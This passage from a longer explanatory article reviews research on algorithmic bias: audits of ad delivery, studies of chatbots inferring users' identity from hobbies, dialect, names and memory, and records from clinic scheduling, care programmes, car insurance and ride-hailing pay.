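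Some of the pairs are better matched than others. Piotr Sapieżyński, who worked on the 2019 study, told MIT Technology Review (*Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs*, 2021) that one could argue selling cars and selling jewellery take different qualifications, but the differences between delivering pizza and delivering groceries are negligible. The design also doesn't rule out differences in interest between men and women. Men may be more likely to click on a Domino's vacancy, in which case Facebook's prediction was accurate but still led it to show the job to fewer women.

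The LinkedIn result is less conclusive than the Facebook one. LinkedIn doesn't tell advertisers the sex of their viewers, so the researchers inferred it from location, using an audience of men from half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other half. LinkedIn also hides counties with very few viewers, which left the researchers unable to assign a sex to 31% to 44% of views in the trials for which they give a breakdown. One delivery-driver trial had only 474 usable views for Domino's, 49% of them by women, and 426 for Instacart, 54% of them by women. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about nine points and could easily miss a smaller one. The single significant LinkedIn trial may be due to chance, since nine tests at this threshold would produce at least one false positive over a third of the time.

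### For-profit and public colleges

In their 2024 study, Imana and colleagues used the same idea to test for racial skew. Black students made up 25% of enrolment at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also offered online degrees and were mostly easy to get into. One pair was Strayer University, where 79% of students were Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% were.

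The first adverts used almost identical wording and showed a logo or a campus with no people. In all six tests (three pairs, each with an original and a flipped audience), Black users made up a larger share of the people shown the for-profit college's advert. The difference was statistically significant in five tests. In one of the Strayer tests, the difference was seven percentage points.

The researchers then chose pictures from the colleges' own advertising, with a Black student for each for-profit college and a white student for each public college. The gap for the Strayer pair rose to 11 points in a comparable test, and all three pairs now showed a significant difference. These ads are closer to what users would see in practice, but the test no longer isolates the effect of the college, because the students in the pictures differed too.

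They also tested three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. Black users made up 52% of the audience for DeVry University's advert and 44% for Colorado State's. The difference was significant for two of the three universities.

Competition from other advertisers could explain small gaps, although Imana and colleagues rule it out because both adverts in a pair faced the same competition. In the earlier example where women cost more to reach, an advert worth 3 cents for every user had an audience that was 60% male. A less appealing advert, worth 2.5 cents for every user, would win 50% of the auctions for men and 25% of those for women, so its audience would be 67% male. The two audiences would differ by seven percentage points even though the system made no distinction between the sexes. Similarly, if Black users were cheaper to reach and the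 for-profit adverts appealed less to everyone, prices could account for some of the racial gap. Prices couldn't account for the much larger differences between the lumber and cashier adverts.

### Google and TikTok

Until recently, researchers had done little research on Google's part in ad delivery. Wu (2025), in *Auditing Google Ad Delivery Optimization for Gender-Based Discrimination in Job Advertisements*, ran 61 experiments on the Google Display Network, which places adverts on websites and apps. Men consistently made up 63% of the audience when adverts could appear anywhere on the network, which is the default setting, but 50% when they appeared only on YouTube's website. An employer who keeps the default may therefore reach mostly men because of where the adverts appear. Changing whether the picture suggested a man or a woman had no consistent effect.

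The state agency in Corpus and Koenecke's study ran two Google Search campaigns between April and November 2024 with identical settings apart from the goal. The agency wanted men and women to see its adverts equally often, because women were underrepresented among the state's business owners. Men accounted for 55.0% of views in the campaign set to maximise clicks and 48.6% in the one set to maximise further activity on the agency's website. Men clicked more often in the clicks campaign, which may be why Google showed them the adverts more, but the researchers couldn't isolate the cause. The percentages exclude people whose sex Google hadn't inferred.

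*From Scroll to Sale* (2026) examines how users' behaviour and the price of their devices relate to the adverts TikTok shows them. The price of a phone could plausibly stand in for its owner's income or age.

### Which signal carried the information

The designs rule out different explanations:

| Design | Explanation it can exclude | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One advert aimed at everyone, with click rates by sex | Men clicked more | Mistaken predictions by the platform |
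| The same advert with different budgets | The advert's content | Why some users cost more |
| Different adverts with the same audience, budget and time | Who was online, and most effects of price | Differences in qualifications or interest |
| Nearly transparent pictures | Viewers' reactions to the picture | What the software recognised in it |
| Matched jobs | Differences in qualifications | Differences in interest |
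| Matched colleges with flipped audiences | Differences between regions | Neighbourhood, or familiarity with a college |

None of these experiments shows which signal carried the information about race or sex. Advertisers can't see the bid, the estimated action rate or the quality score for any user, and they don't learn which auctions they lost. They get only totals for the people who saw the advert.

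The tests of skew by sex may not involve a proxy variable. Facebook users state their sex on their profiles, so the system could have used it directly. Race is more likely to involve proxies, because users don't state it in the same way. But Facebook still had its "affinity" categories in 2019, and these could have acted as a ready-made estimate of race in Ali and colleagues' tests.

The education tests came after Facebook had dropped those categories, and the flipped audiences make region an unlikely explanation. Imana and colleagues suggest that the algorithm learned from users' past contact with colleges and from the behaviour of similar users. If for-profit colleges had advertised heavily to Black people in the past, a user with a similar online history might get a higher predicted action rate for those colleges' ads. Neighbourhood could also have contributed, because flipping the regions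 doesn't control for where Black and white voters live within each region.

To identify a signal, researchers would need to change it while keeping everything else about the user the same. Some earlier experiments on Google came close to this. Sweeney (2013) found that searches for names given mainly to Black babies were more likely to bring up adverts suggesting an arrest record than searches for names given mainly to white babies. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) found that Google showed fewer adverts related to high-paying jobs to accounts set to female than to accounts set to male. Both experiments identified an input that affected which adverts appeared, but not whether the advertisers or Google's algorithm caused the difference.

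Doing the same for years of clicks would require realistic fake accounts, which take a lot of work to create and which most platforms forbid. Meta could test a signal more directly by rerunning its predictions without that signal. If the gap stayed the same, the signal might still have played a part, because other signals can carry the same information (redundant encoding).

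## Experiments on chatbots: what a model assumes from hobbies, dialect and memory

Researchers can ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times and change only one signal about the user, such as a name or a hobby. Outsiders can't do this with an advertising platform. If a model's weights are public, researchers can also measure its internal activity as it produces an answer.

Most of these experiments concern implicit personalisation, in which a language model infers a user's identity and tailors its answers to it without being asked to. For example, a model might infer from a chat about dressmaking that the user is a woman, and therefore suggest different jobs when the user asks for career advice. This is implicit personalisation whether or not the inference is right.

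Cues about a user's identity can reach a chatbot through the current conversation, stored memory or custom instructions. ChatGPT's memory feature keeps facts from earlier chats, while custom instructions are a profile that the user writes. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI's own researchers, reported that the most common memory was the user's name and that ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats.

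### Stereotyped hobbies and an assumed identity

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 artificial conversations to test whether stereotyped interests affect the identity a model infers. Each conversation had an introduction followed by six requests for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some requests mentioned neutral items, such as bread, while others mentioned items stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian users or beer with men. In some conversations the user began by stating their age, gender, race or socio-economic status. The researchers tested three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

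Models often avoid answering when a user asks them to guess the user's race, so the researchers also used probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Each layer of the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, $h$. The probe gives each group $g$ a score,

$$\text{score}_g = w_g \cdot h + b_g,$$

and picks the group with the highest score. The researchers trained the probes on introductions that either stated an identity or gave no information, and then applied them at several points in the longer conversations.

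When users didn't state their race but discussed stereotypically Asian interests, the probe on Gemma predicted "Asian" 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. On Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Users who asked the models directly about their demographics would have learned little of this, because the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers. Indirect requests revealed more. For example, when asked for a story about the user attending a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

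Stating an identity helped, but it didn't always override the stereotypes. Gemma's probe picked the stereotyped group more often than the stated one for non-binary users, white users and anyone whose interests were stereotypically Asian or Hispanic (56% to 74% of conversations, compared with 24% to 39%). Llama's probe picked the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's answers to indirect questions also mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 8 to 26 percentage points.

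The probes on Gemma and Llama drifted towards classing users as children even in neutral conversations, so they may not work reliably on text much longer than the introductions they were trained on. A probe that has learned to recognise the word "Asian" might also respond to miso soup without the model having inferred anything about the user. The answers to indirect questions are better evidence than the probe figures because they show a change that a user would see.

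### Real conversations

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used over 34,000 real chatbot conversations from about 2,700 people who had reported their own demographics. They added questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, the law and politics to the end of each conversation, and compared the answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

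The gaps between groups were small. Statistically significant gaps in recommended salary between the two most different groups averaged $360 and were at most $571. On the other topics, the largest gap was 4.9 percentage points, or about 2.5 questions out of 50. Individual conversations had a much larger effect, changing the recommended salary by up to $20,000.

The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model, to infer users' characteristics from their conversations. Gender and English proficiency were the only two of the seven characteristics on which it did better than always naming the most common category.

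Conversation topic predicted the advice better than demographics did. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel, and lower ones after conversations about budget travel or job hunting. Younger people talked about job hunting more, which helps explain why they were recommended slightly lower salaries. Topic can therefore act as a proxy variable for age even if the model never infers anyone's age. Some links are hard to explain. For example, people who had discussed pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor.

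Topic still accounts for only part of the variation. The table shows the average difference between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two users.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two people from the same group who discussed the same topic got recommendations almost $1,500 apart. A change of topic added about $180 to that difference, and a change of group added $14 or less. The topic categories were broad, so some of the $1,500 difference could come from details they didn't capture.

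### Turning the effect off

If internal activity carries an assumed identity, changing that activity should change the answers. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández tried this by adding a multiple of the probe's weights for a chosen group to the model's activity:

$$h' = h + N w_g$$

This technique, known as steering, worked well when users had stated who they were. After steering towards the stated group, the models rated that group the most likely in over 77% of conversations, despite the stereotypes. If $N$ was too large, the answers consisted only of the group's name. Steering towards "no information" mostly failed to stop the models from assuming an identity, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

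In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Yan, Wu and Le tried to remove the effect of identity cues on a model's answers. They tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4. For each of nine identities, they used 50 pairs of conversations that matched except for cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration or teenage slang. Every conversation ended with a request for five films. The researchers measured how much the recommended films' plots differed within each pair, and the share of films that GPT-4o judged to be associated with the cued group.

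Cues suggesting a Black user or a child changed the recommendations significantly in all five models, but cues suggesting a white user did not do so in any of them.

To find the layers that carried the effect, Yan and colleagues swapped internal activity between the two versions of a conversation and checked which swaps changed the output. They then measured the difference in activity at those layers,

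$$\Delta = h_{\text{cued}} - h_{\text{neutral}}.$$

Recommendations tended to change more in conversations with a larger difference. The correlation reached 0.87 for Asian cues in Llama, but was much weaker for cues that had little effect on which films were recommended.

For the removal, they averaged $\Delta$ across conversations to get a direction $v$ of length 1, and subtracted the activity along it:

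$$h' = h - \alpha (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes this component exactly. The strongest results come from $\alpha = 5$, which leaves $-4$ times the original component and so pushes the model strongly in the opposite direction. At that setting, the share of race-associated films recommended by Qwen3 8B fell by 12.8 percentage points in conversations that also had age cues, and by 9.2 points in those that also had gender cues. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points across the three models used for this part.

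Removal also worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics. On Qwen3 8B, removal changed the film plots up to 9.2 times as much as the instruction did, though both effects in that comparison were small (0.055 and 0.006). On Mistral, the instruction sometimes moved recommendations further towards the stereotype. In the 2026 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, telling models not to base advice on user characteristics worked only for political questions.

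Removing one kind of cue without affecting another was difficult. In 18 tests on conversations with two kinds of cue, the targeted films became significantly less common in seven, and the other kind stayed unchanged in only three of those seven. A developer who tried to remove the effect of race could therefore also lose useful tailoring by age, such as recommending suitable films for a child.

### Names and opinions in ChatGPT's memory

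Eloundou and colleagues replayed the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations with different names attached, using 1.1 million prompts and six OpenAI models. They found no significant difference by gender or race in answer quality, as rated by GPT-4o.

They also looked for harmful stereotypes. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Giving the first kind of answer to a woman and the second to a man would count as a stereotype. But a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so such pairs can arise by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of pairs that went the other way:

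$$\text{net rate} = P(\text{stereotyped pair}) - P(\text{reversed pair})$$

The net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model on a random sample of chats. It was highest when users asked for a story, at over 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and under 1% for the newer models. Across tasks, the rate was about twice as high when a name was stored in memory as when the same kind of name was in custom instructions.

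The results for race are less reliable than those for gender. GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated with human ratings at 0.86, but its ratings of stereotypes about Hispanic users correlated at only 0.34. The design also can't detect bias related to how people write or what they ask about, because the message stayed the same when the name changed.

Memory can hold opinions as well as names. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, typical Republican or Democratic views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. Repeating a list of short statements ten times stored nothing in memory, but eight messages discussing abortion rights produced a detailed memory. Twenty messages opposing diversity programmes weren't enough, and the researchers eventually had to tell ChatGPT to remember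 that view.

They then asked eight questions in new chats. When asked how to improve the world, the version with Republican custom instructions recommended church programmes and secure borders, while the Democratic version recommended climate action and education for girls. Memory also changed what the answers emphasised. The accounts gave similar answers about the effects of climate change, and their choice of news stories showed no political pattern.

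This is suggestive, but the researchers collected only one answer from each version to most questions. They measured overlap in wording by dividing the number of words two answers shared by the total number of distinct words in the two answers. The Republican answers based on memory had an average overlap of 0.23 with those based on custom instructions, slightly less than their 0.24 overlap with the Democratic answers based on memory. Ordinary variation between answers could therefore account for much of the difference in wording, though probably not for the advice about borders.

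### Dialect

The best-known study of dialect is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). It adapted the matched-guise method, in which listeners judge speakers who express the same thing in different dialects or languages. The researchers gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English, and measured how likely the models were to apply various adjectives to each writer. Most models associated African American English with adjectives that were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s. The associations were more favourable when the text stated the person's race.

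The dialect effect was no smaller in larger models or in models trained on human feedback. But Eloundou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which often uses human feedback, cut name-based gender stereotypes to between a third and a twelfth of their earlier level. A developer could therefore reduce stereotyping based on names while leaving the dialect effect in place.

Later work found the same kind of bias in newer models, but the effects can be small. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open models on 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English, with adjectives that a landlord, neighbour or roommate might use. African American English made negative adjectives about 17% more likely on average. Nigerian Pidgin also made them more likely, but standard Nigerian English made them less likely than standard American English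 did, so prejudice against Nigerians in general can't explain the result for Pidgin.

Unfamiliar text might explain part of the dialect effect. In the roommate test, Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of both "loud" and "quiet", which makes little sense as a stereotype. The effects of dialect were also only modestly larger than those of trivial differences, such as whether someone likes red or blue.

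In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The ratings were more biased against African American English when the models saw both tweets together, as they might when ranking job applicants. Naming the dialect also increased the bias. The researchers present this as contradicting the 2024 study, but that study named the person's race, not the dialect, so both results could be right.

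### Different cues, different conclusions

Many studies use a single cue, often a name, and treat the result as the model's bias towards a group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (January 2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested whether other cues would give the same result. They sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, asking for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled race by a name, dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and gender by the same cues except dialect.

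The kind of cue mattered more than the group it signalled. The researchers measured how each cue changed the answers across many prompts. The changes for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, but the correlation between different kinds of cue for the same group was only about 0.66.

In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, Black users got more favourable answers than white users with at least one cue and less favourable answers with another, by margins too large to put down to chance. The same was true of men and women. A test using only one cue would have found a gap in the opposite direction from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% of the time for gender.

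One reason is that the models often don't recognise the group that a cue is meant to signal. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model to guess the user's race, allowing "unknown" as an answer. The table shows how often each model identified users with a Black cue as Black.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Name, depending on the list | 4.7% to 11.2% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
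| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% |

A cue can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't identify the user's group. OLMo never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect affected its answers more than the other models' answers. Cues also differ in other ways, such as readability, which was a significant predictor of the answers in all nine combinations.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, also from January 2026, reached a similar conclusion from 10.5 million responses by seven models. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues looked for differences by age, gender and race in eight kinds of task, 24 comparisons in all. Names in the system prompt, the background text given to a model before the user's message, produced a significant difference in only one comparison, real conversation histories in nine, and users' explicit statements about themselves in 20.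 The figure for histories may be too high, because the researchers used only five conversations for each identity, and a few unusual topics could have created a gap.

A names-only test therefore can't show that a chatbot treats groups equally. The low rate of stereotypes OpenAI found is good evidence about names in the models it tested, but it doesn't show how those models respond to dialect or past conversations. Adding more names wouldn't help much, since three separate lists in Tonneau and colleagues' study produced almost identical changes. A gap that appears with names may also not appear with other cues. Names rarely produced gaps in the opposite direction from the majority of cues, but the gaps were usually very small.

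None of these studies tested the assistants that most people were using in late 2026. The closest was GPT-5.2, which researchers tested through OpenAI's programming interface, where it may behave differently than it does in ChatGPT.

### When tailoring becomes worse help

Tailoring can be harmless or useful, and the studies use different tests to decide when it becomes a problem:

| Study | What it treats as a problem |
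|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | Lower-quality answers or harmful stereotypes, with other differences recorded separately |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2025 | An identity inferred from stereotypes, especially against the user's own statement |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Any gap on questions where race and gender shouldn't affect the answer |
| Yan and colleagues | A shift towards stereotyped films, though some tailoring by age may be useful |
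| Karadal and Keküllüoğlu | A narrower range of views, on questions with several acceptable answers |

The dialect studies measure associations and ratings, so they don't directly show that anyone would get worse help.

When a question has a correct answer, accuracy is the clearest test of whether some users get worse help. Weeber and colleagues asked models to judge 500 medical claims that fact-checkers had already assessed. With some cues, accuracy was more than five percentage points lower for non-binary users than for men. A gap in recommended salaries is harder to judge because the questions had no agreed right answer, although two equally qualified people should presumably get the same recommendation.

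Giving everyone the same answer isn't always the right goal in medicine. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea are signs of a heart attack in many women but wouldn't be an emergency for most men. A chatbot that reassured everyone with those symptoms could put women at greater risk.

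## Operating records: appointments, care, insurance, pay and prices

The chatbot experiments used prompts that researchers had written or replayed, whereas records from clinics, hospitals and ride-hailing platforms cover decisions about real patients and drivers. Researchers who work from records usually can't change one signal and hold everything else fixed, so they have to infer how a gap arose. They usually suspect that people's circumstances constrain what they do, their behaviour feeds into a score, and the score determines how the system treats them.

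### Double-booking the patients who may not come

Clinics lose a lot of time to missed appointments. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* puts these at 12% to 80% of visits across healthcare settings. Many clinics respond by overbooking. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* describes a more advanced version called predictive overbooking. A model estimates each patient's chance of attending, and the clinic gives some patients the same appointment time, expecting that not all will come.

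Suppose a doctor spends 30 minutes with each patient, and the clinic has to book two people into one slot. If each has a 90% chance of attending, both will come 81% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, both will come only 36% of the time, so the clinic does better by double-booking the second pair. When both do come, one of them waits half an hour despite having kept the appointment, and the delay may spread to later patients.

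Rates of missed visits also differ by race. *Disparities in high risk prenatal care adherence along racial and ethnic lines* summarises a study of 71,178 neurology patients, in which the odds of missing a visit were 1.47 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. If 15% of white patients missed a visit, about 21% of Black patients would. The two groups' risks overlap heavily, but a scheduler that double-books the patients most likely to miss a visit can still double-book Black patients much more often.

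Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied a large specialty clinic whose Black patients missed more visits than its other patients. They found that the best existing scheduling methods made Black patients in the clinic's data wait about 30% longer. Those methods choose the schedule with the lowest cost,

$$C = w_1 W + w_2 O + w_3 I,$$

where $W$ is the waiting time of all patients, $O$ is the provider's overtime, $I$ is the provider's idle time, and the weights reflect how much the clinic cares about each. Nothing in this formula discourages a schedule that loads the waiting onto one group.

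The researchers' alternative replaces $W$ with the waiting time of whichever racial group would wait longest. Shifting delays onto Black patients then raises the cost, even if total waiting time stays the same. This schedule eliminated the racial gap and cost about as much as the standard one, probably because some non-Black patients also have a high risk of missing visits, so the clinic can change who shares a slot without causing many more clashes. Samorani and colleagues also tried methods that ignored race, but none was both fair and efficient.

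Attendance records don't show why someone missed a visit. A patient whose shifts change at short notice might attend reliably if the clinic offered evening appointments, but the model would give her the same score as someone who tends to forget. Double-booking their slots reduces the time the clinic loses to missed visits, but it doesn't help either patient attend.

### When spending stands in for need

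Health systems also use scores to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm of a kind that affected millions of American patients. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and health systems spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs because Black patients had poorer access to care.

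When a programme selects patients by predicted cost, those in a group that receives less spending for the same level of need must be in greater need to qualify. Suppose the health system spends $1,000 for each unit of need on patients in group A and $800 on patients in group B, and the programme takes anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. A patient in group A qualifies with 10 units of need, while a patient in group B must have 12.5.

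Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They calculated this from the records and did not observe a redesigned programme. The illness measures came from the same health system, so they may have missed undiagnosed conditions in patients who rarely saw a doctor. If so, the true gap could be larger.

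The problem here is the model's target, spending, rather than an input such as a postcode, whose link with race may lead a model to treat racial groups differently. Even a model that predicted every patient's spending perfectly would rank someone with poor access to care below an equally sick person with good access, whether or not it could infer anyone's race.

The two problems can reinforce each other, though. In the earlier regression example, $c$ was the effect of group membership on the outcome once the other signal was known. Among equally sick patients, race might have no such effect on future illness but a clear effect on future spending. Signals that carry information about race would then help a model predict spending much more than they would help it predict illness.

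### Late-night trips and car insurance

Some car insurers base part of a customer's premium on data from a phone app or plug-in device that records mileage, speed, braking and time of day. Many count trips in the small hours as risky because drivers are more likely to be tired or drunk and can't see as well. In American road-safety figures, deaths per mile are roughly three times as high at night as by day.

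But that figure is an average for everyone on the road, including drunk drivers, and most insurance claims involve much less serious crashes. A hospital cleaner driving home at 2 a.m. may therefore not be three times as likely to make a claim as she would be at 2 p.m. Her risk is probably still higher than in the daytime, because she may be tired after a shift and a drunk driver could hit her.

Suppose commuters make 6 claims per million late-night miles and other late-night drivers make 12. If each group drives half of the miles, an insurer that knows only the time of day will base everyone's price on the average of 9, and commuters will pay 50% too much for those miles. The insurer could try to identify commuters by looking for regular trips to the same place, but it would have to record where its customers go.

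Whether the overcharge falls on a protected group depends partly on who works at night. If every overnight worker in Wong and colleagues' survey paid an extra $100 a year, the average cost per worker would be under $3 higher for Black workers than for white workers, $7.50 higher for men than for women, and about $43 higher in protective services than in education. These figures are based on the assumption that everyone drives to work, and exclude late-night trips for other reasons.

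Insurers can measure how claims vary by time of day from their own files, but comparing premiums by race is harder because they don't usually know their customers' race. To test whether night-driving scores overcharge a protected group, a regulator or actuary would need claims per mile for commuters and other drivers separately, and then the ratio of claims to premiums in each racial group. Death rates by hour can't replace either measurement, so any overcharge is still largely an inference.

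### One pay formula, two average wages

Ride-hailing records include both what drivers did and what they earned. A 2021 paper by Cook, Diamond and colleagues found that women driving for Uber in the United States earned about 7% less per hour than men, even though the pay formula took no account of a driver's sex. According to the summary in *Driving the Drivers* (Chen, Luo and Yuan, 2023), experience on the platform, where drivers worked and how fast they drove explained the whole gap. Where they worked depended mostly on where they lived and to a lesser extent on safety.

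A commentary in the *Star Tribune* attributed the pay gap between male and female Uber drivers more to how the algorithm rewarded work than to differences between men and women. It noted that some common causes of pay gaps didn't apply at Uber, because drivers didn't negotiate their pay and because bonuses for longer hours made no material difference.

Both accounts can be right, because a company chooses which behaviour to reward in its pay formula. Suppose a driver earns $1 per mile and 20 cents per minute while carrying passengers. At an average of 30 miles an hour she earns $42 per hour of driving, and at 31 miles an hour she earns $43, or 2.4% more. If the company paid only by the minute, driving faster would not raise her hourly pay. So even if speed explains a pay gap, that doesn't show that the formula is neutral, though the company may have good reasons to reward drivers who finish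 trips sooner.

Differences in the trips drivers receive can also create a pay gap. *When Do Amenity Preferences Generate a Gender Wage Gap?* (2026) distinguishes a wage-setting channel, in which platforms price job features that men and women value differently, from a matching channel, in which the algorithm steers men and women towards different jobs.

Chen, Luo and Yuan studied how an unnamed Asian platform that paid every driver the same fares matched drivers with passengers. Drivers earned points for hours worked over the previous 30 days, and certain times of day earned more. Drivers with more points got priority for nearby ride requests. The researchers had records of every completed trip in one city in December 2018. They couldn't see the scores, so they classed drivers as favoured if they had worked at least two consecutive hours around midday or at night on eight or more of the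 month's 21 weekdays.

| | Favoured drivers | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 23,712 | 16,392 |
| Women | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Without local residence permits | 69% | 53% |
| Hours worked in the month | 159 | 26 |
| Minutes waiting for orders, per hour worked | 18.6 | 20.4 |
| Revenue per hour, local currency | 50.4 | 46.5 |

Favoured drivers earned about 8% more than others working in the same hour and districts. They received more orders, waited less and had fewer passengers cancel. Chen, Luo and Yuan tested whether choosing better areas, driving faster, knowing better routes or being pickier about orders explained the difference, and concluded that none did.

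The table implies that about 48% of women and 59% of men were favoured. If the bonus was 8% for both sexes, the priority rule would create a pay gap of only about 1% between men and women. A rule can therefore have a large effect on individual drivers but a small one on the average gap between groups, because many men work short hours and many women work long ones.

Drivers from outside the area, who have less access to local housing and schools, were more likely to be favoured because they tended to work longer hours. The researchers' economic model suggests that these drivers would be worse off if the platform dropped the rule. Women who already worked long hours would tend to be worse off too, while women who preferred flexible hours would gain, so the effect on women overall is unclear. Passengers would pay about 8% more.

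### From dynamic pay to personal pay

Ride-hailing companies have since moved away from fixed rates. *Upfront Fares* explains that the fares Uber offers American drivers can now depend on factors such as demand at the destination, as well as time and distance. These factors describe the trip, so a fare can be dynamic (changing from moment to moment) without being personal (depending on who the driver is).

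*On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) uses "algorithmic wage discrimination" for the spread of variable, opaque pay practices that resemble price discrimination against consumers. The term doesn't imply that pay differs by race or sex. Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* reviewed 500 AI firms and judged that 20 sold products at high risk of producing such practices, but it didn't measure anyone's pay.

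The best public records of Uber's British system come from drivers who used their legal right to a copy of their data. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023. In the following year, its median cut of the fare rose, and on some trips it kept as much as 50%. Most drivers earned less per hour after inflation, though a small number earned more, and drivers spent more of their time waiting for work.

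The drivers were volunteers recruited through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have been unhappier with their pay than most. Comparing two periods also can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from that of other changes, such as more drivers joining the platform. The study's main questions were about pay, Uber's cut, waiting and predictability, not differences by race or sex.

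Kala (2025), in *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, used a stronger design. Uber moved American drivers to algorithmic pay in stages from 2022, so Kala could compare changes in earnings between drivers who had switched and those who hadn't yet. Average earnings per trip fell, and pay became more individual and more unequal, although trips were allocated more efficiently. Inequality between drivers could rise without changing the pay gap between men and women if similar proportions of each gained and lost.

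There is less evidence on passengers' fares. Binns and colleagues found that passengers paid more after the change in Britain, and they cite an earlier study that found price differences between neighbourhoods. If racial groups live in different neighbourhoods, location-based fares can differ by race even if the company never looks at a passenger's profile.

### The claim against Uber in Amsterdam

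*Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the foundation Worker Info Exchange International had sued Uber at the Amsterdam District Court on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. The foundation alleges that Uber's systems for setting pay and allocating work make significant decisions about drivers automatically, in breach of EU data protection law. It also objects to Uber's use of drivers' personal data to train its algorithms.

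The foundation commissioned the consultancy Oxera to estimate the losses, and the press reported an average of £5,300 a year for affected British drivers. The official extract from the writ, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, makes clear that the averages cover only drivers who lost money:

| | Drivers whose hourly earnings fell | Their average loss per year |
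|---|---|---|
| Britain | 66.7% | £5,337 |
| Netherlands | 48% | €7,508 |

Just over half of the Dutch drivers in the data did not lose out. Oxera's estimates are preliminary, and the data, which the foundation obtained through access requests, may not represent all drivers. The foundation's financial backer, Innsworth Capital, could receive up to 25% of drivers' compensation, according to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*

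Before the foundation sued, Uber had denied setting pay individually. In Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses ‘behavioural patterns’*, a spokesperson called it "categorically false" that the company used personal data to set individual prices. The spokesperson said the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had been talking about drivers' preferences.

Uber's denial and part of the foundation's case could both be true. A company could train a model on thousands of drivers' decisions to accept or refuse trips, then use it to set pay based only on each trip's time and place. If drivers in one district tended to accept low offers because they had few other ways to earn money, the model could learn to offer less there. Every driver offered the same trip would be offered the same pay, but a group more likely to work in that district would earn less on average.

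The extract from the writ doesn't allege discrimination by race or sex. A court could therefore rule for the drivers because Uber made unlawful automated decisions, without finding that any protected group earned less because of them.

### Choice, constraint and algorithm in the same records

The studies measured different parts of the chain:

| System | Constraint | Behaviour | Score or formula | Treatment |
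|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic overbooking | Assumed | Missed visits, measured | Predicted risk, measured | Waiting time, calculated from schedules |
| Care programme | Poor access, inferred from lower spending | Use of care, measured as spending | Predicted cost, measured | Extra places, calculated |
| Night-driving scores | Night work, measured in a separate survey | Driving to and from work, assumed | Varies by insurer | Higher premiums, assumed |
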